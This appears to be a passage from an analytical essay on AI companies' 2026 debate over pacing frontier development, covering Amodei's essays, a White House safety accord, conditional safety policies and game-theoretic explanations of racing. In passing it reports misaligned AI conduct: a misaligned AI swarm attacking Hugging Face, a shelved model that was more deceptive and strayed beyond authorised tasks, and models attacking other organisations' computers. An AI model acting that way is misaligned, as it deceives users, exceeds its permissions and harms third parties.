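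Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company, but its endorsement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Pachocki soon went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

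### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that he thought a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable and similarly misaligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

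Amodei's definition of pacing is close to the one used here. Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed that with current models to study, researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two.

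His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
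- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The plan resembles Fudenberg and Koh's advice to put evaluators inside companies. But only its first step was unconditional, and that step requires Anthropic to accept monitoring but doesn't require it to slow down.

Musk endorsed the essay an hour after it appeared, Altman that afternoon and Hassabis in the evening. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the last endorsement came nine hours after the essay. None of the three committed his company to a particular speed in these posts, and Hassabis said the details still needed work.

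AI stocks fell the following week, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin sees the market as a strong incentive against slowing down. In the models, this incentive is a private penalty on pacing. If investors' disappointment lowers a firm's payoff by 1 whenever it paces in the two-firm example, the shared loss needed to make mutual pacing an equilibrium rises from 31 to 41, and the loss needed to rule out mutual racing rises from 67 to 87.

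### The White House response and the accord

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an attempt to influence the November elections. Some members of Congress wanted to legislate, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. State lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the companies to agree among themselves on a pacing framework.

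On 29 September, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

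The accord created no new legal requirements but left open the possibility of writing its measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding. On the same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

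Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in October. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force's chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the six signatories (with SpaceX now representing xAI). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House used weaker wording for the board committees, saying the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for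 external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An agreement like this leaves the incentives to race almost unchanged because it neither limits how fast companies develop AI nor penalizes companies that break it. The auditors assess whether a company's controls work, not how fast it is developing AI. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the pact lets companies decide the scope of their own oversight.

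The accord could still help if the companies are in a stag hunt, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Rivals that fear competition law have few other places to discuss restraint. The accord could also make a race less dangerous without slowing it, if the auditors find faults the companies would have missed.

Microsoft, which wasn't among the signatories, asked for more than they did. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, describes a race "run without rules" and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes debating whether to forbid the most dangerous capabilities. Mandatory testing would work like the licence described earlier, since a developer that raced might not be able to profit from winning.

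### What the companies released and what they held back

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

This decision meant that OpenAI gave up a release while its rivals were free to go ahead, so it is better evidence of restraint than any of the statements. But OpenAI would have borne much of the harm from releasing a model that deceives its users, through lost customers and legal claims, so a company that considered only its own losses could have made the same decision. OpenAI also kept developing models, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

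Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. Epoch AI, a research group, gave it 174 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, up from the previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equaled about four months of progress. Epoch found that Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later.

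Those scores show no sign of a slowdown, but they can't rule one out. The companies may have done much of the work on these models before September, so a decision to slow down that month might not show in public releases until 2027. This is the detection lag from Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it affects outside observers as much as it does rivals.

In China, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot gave up some performance to reduce misuse, even though no agreement required it. But the model still scored far above the previous one, which got 33 percent, and Moonshot published the new model's weights in November, so it can't withdraw the model if someone finds a way to misuse it. Even so, removing the material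 is a small counterexample to the view that Chinese developers have no safety qualms, which Berkowitz attributes to Sacks and other critics of a slowdown.

The discovery of weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December had a similar result: Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods but announced no pause.

Developers also kept seeking investment. Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public so it could make safety decisions more confidently, but Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

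### Commitments that depend on rivals

Some companies had written conditions for relaxing their safeguards into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

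Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add only a little to it. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with one that dropped an earlier promise to stop training if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. It said that nobody would benefit if only Anthropic stopped while competitors carried on.

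The same reasoning makes the shared loss cancel in the RAND model and in Tan's. It holds only if a second careless developer adds little risk.

A clause like this can also support restraint, because it resembles the conditional strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A rival has less to gain from carelessness if it knows Anthropic will match it. For this to work, Anthropic must be able to tell when a rival has lowered its standards, and must restore its own when the rival does. Otherwise a false report about one developer could lead all of them to relax their safeguards. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the condition is met, so it could easily use the clause as an excuse to lower its standards.

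In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made a promise without such a condition. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He didn't expect this to happen, and called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Instead he proposed a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
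- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a wider duty to pace the frontier

He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

### Explanations that fit the same facts

Commentators usually call the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But wanting assurance is typical of a stag hunt, because assurance would be useless in a strict prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's plan covers both possibilities, since evaluators would provide assurance and a law could impose a penalty.

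If the companies are in a stag hunt, they keep racing because they have failed to coordinate. The events of 12 September should have helped, because afterwards each of the four leaders knew that the others had publicly acknowledged the danger. By early December they still hadn't announced a common limit on speed. Twelve weeks is a short time to build a verification system and get legal permission to agree on limits, so the delay is only weak evidence against this explanation. But it does suggest that they needed more than common knowledge of the danger.

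The companies may also privately think the risk is low. Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, and believes that developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices. A developer that is confident in its own choices has little reason to worry about moving fast, and in Tan's model it has a reason to stay ahead of less careful rivals. A low estimate of the risk also fits a New York Times report, cited by Basu, that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started attacking other organisations' computers.

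On the other hand, Amodei expects a lot from an extra year or two, so he probably thinks that speed adds more than a little danger. Anthropic's warning to investors doesn't help settle the matter, because companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus.

Even a company that sincerely fears a disaster may expect to lose too little from it to be deterred. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is less than half of a $2 trillion valuation, and most of the damage would fall on other people. In the two-firm example, a firm's own loss had to be about three times the whole prize before it would pace, even if its rival was pacing too. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing, so a company that races today might not race if it faced a much larger disaster.

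Another explanation is that the companies want to shut out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is currently winning. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader, and small firms would find it harder than large ones to afford outside evaluators and audits.

This explanation fits Anthropic better than its rivals, who would be agreeing to stay behind. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic let evaluators in before any law required it, unless the company hoped to influence the rules. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rules for everyone relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety, which would be a less cynical reason to seek regulation. The employees' statement is harder to explain as a business strategy, particularly the anonymous signatures.

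National rivalry would explain why the offers are limited. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He also wants an extra year or two for safety research, but if the American lead is only a few months, companies in democracies can't provide that much time without China's agreement. The limit also explains why he combines pacing with chip controls, since a larger lead would allow a longer slowdown. China's government treated the combination as an attempt at containment.

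These explanations can all be partly true. A failure to coordinate, made worse by rivalry with China, probably fits the leaders' statements best, because the leaders asked for verification and common limits and said what was stopping them. But the releases alone fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well, and a company in one would have reason to make the same statements.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

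| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A company slows for months while its rivals visibly don't | It privately thinks the danger is high |
| Companies keep to a verified limit that carries no penalty | They had failed to coordinate |
| Companies break the limit wherever evaluators can't look | They are in a prisoner's dilemma |
| Large companies oppose penalties on their own racing but support costly licences for everyone | They want to shut out rivals |
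| American companies slow down more as their lead over China grows | National rivalry was holding them back |
| No company slows, even with a long lead and rivals that have slowed | They think the danger is low, or are in a prisoner's dilemma |

The last observation has two possible explanations, because a company that fears disaster may still race if the prize is large enough. Companies' internal risk estimates could help show which is correct, if they were recorded before anyone asked for them.

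The deadlines of 31 December and 31 January won't provide much of this evidence, because forming a team and hiring an auditor are small burdens compared with losing a lead. A company would probably do both under any of these explanations. Embedded evaluators could learn more if companies let them report what share of computing power goes into making models more capable, and whether that share falls when a model fails a safety test. If the government also allowed the companies to agree on a limit, and they still didn't adopt one, it would be much harder to blame a lack of trust or competition law.
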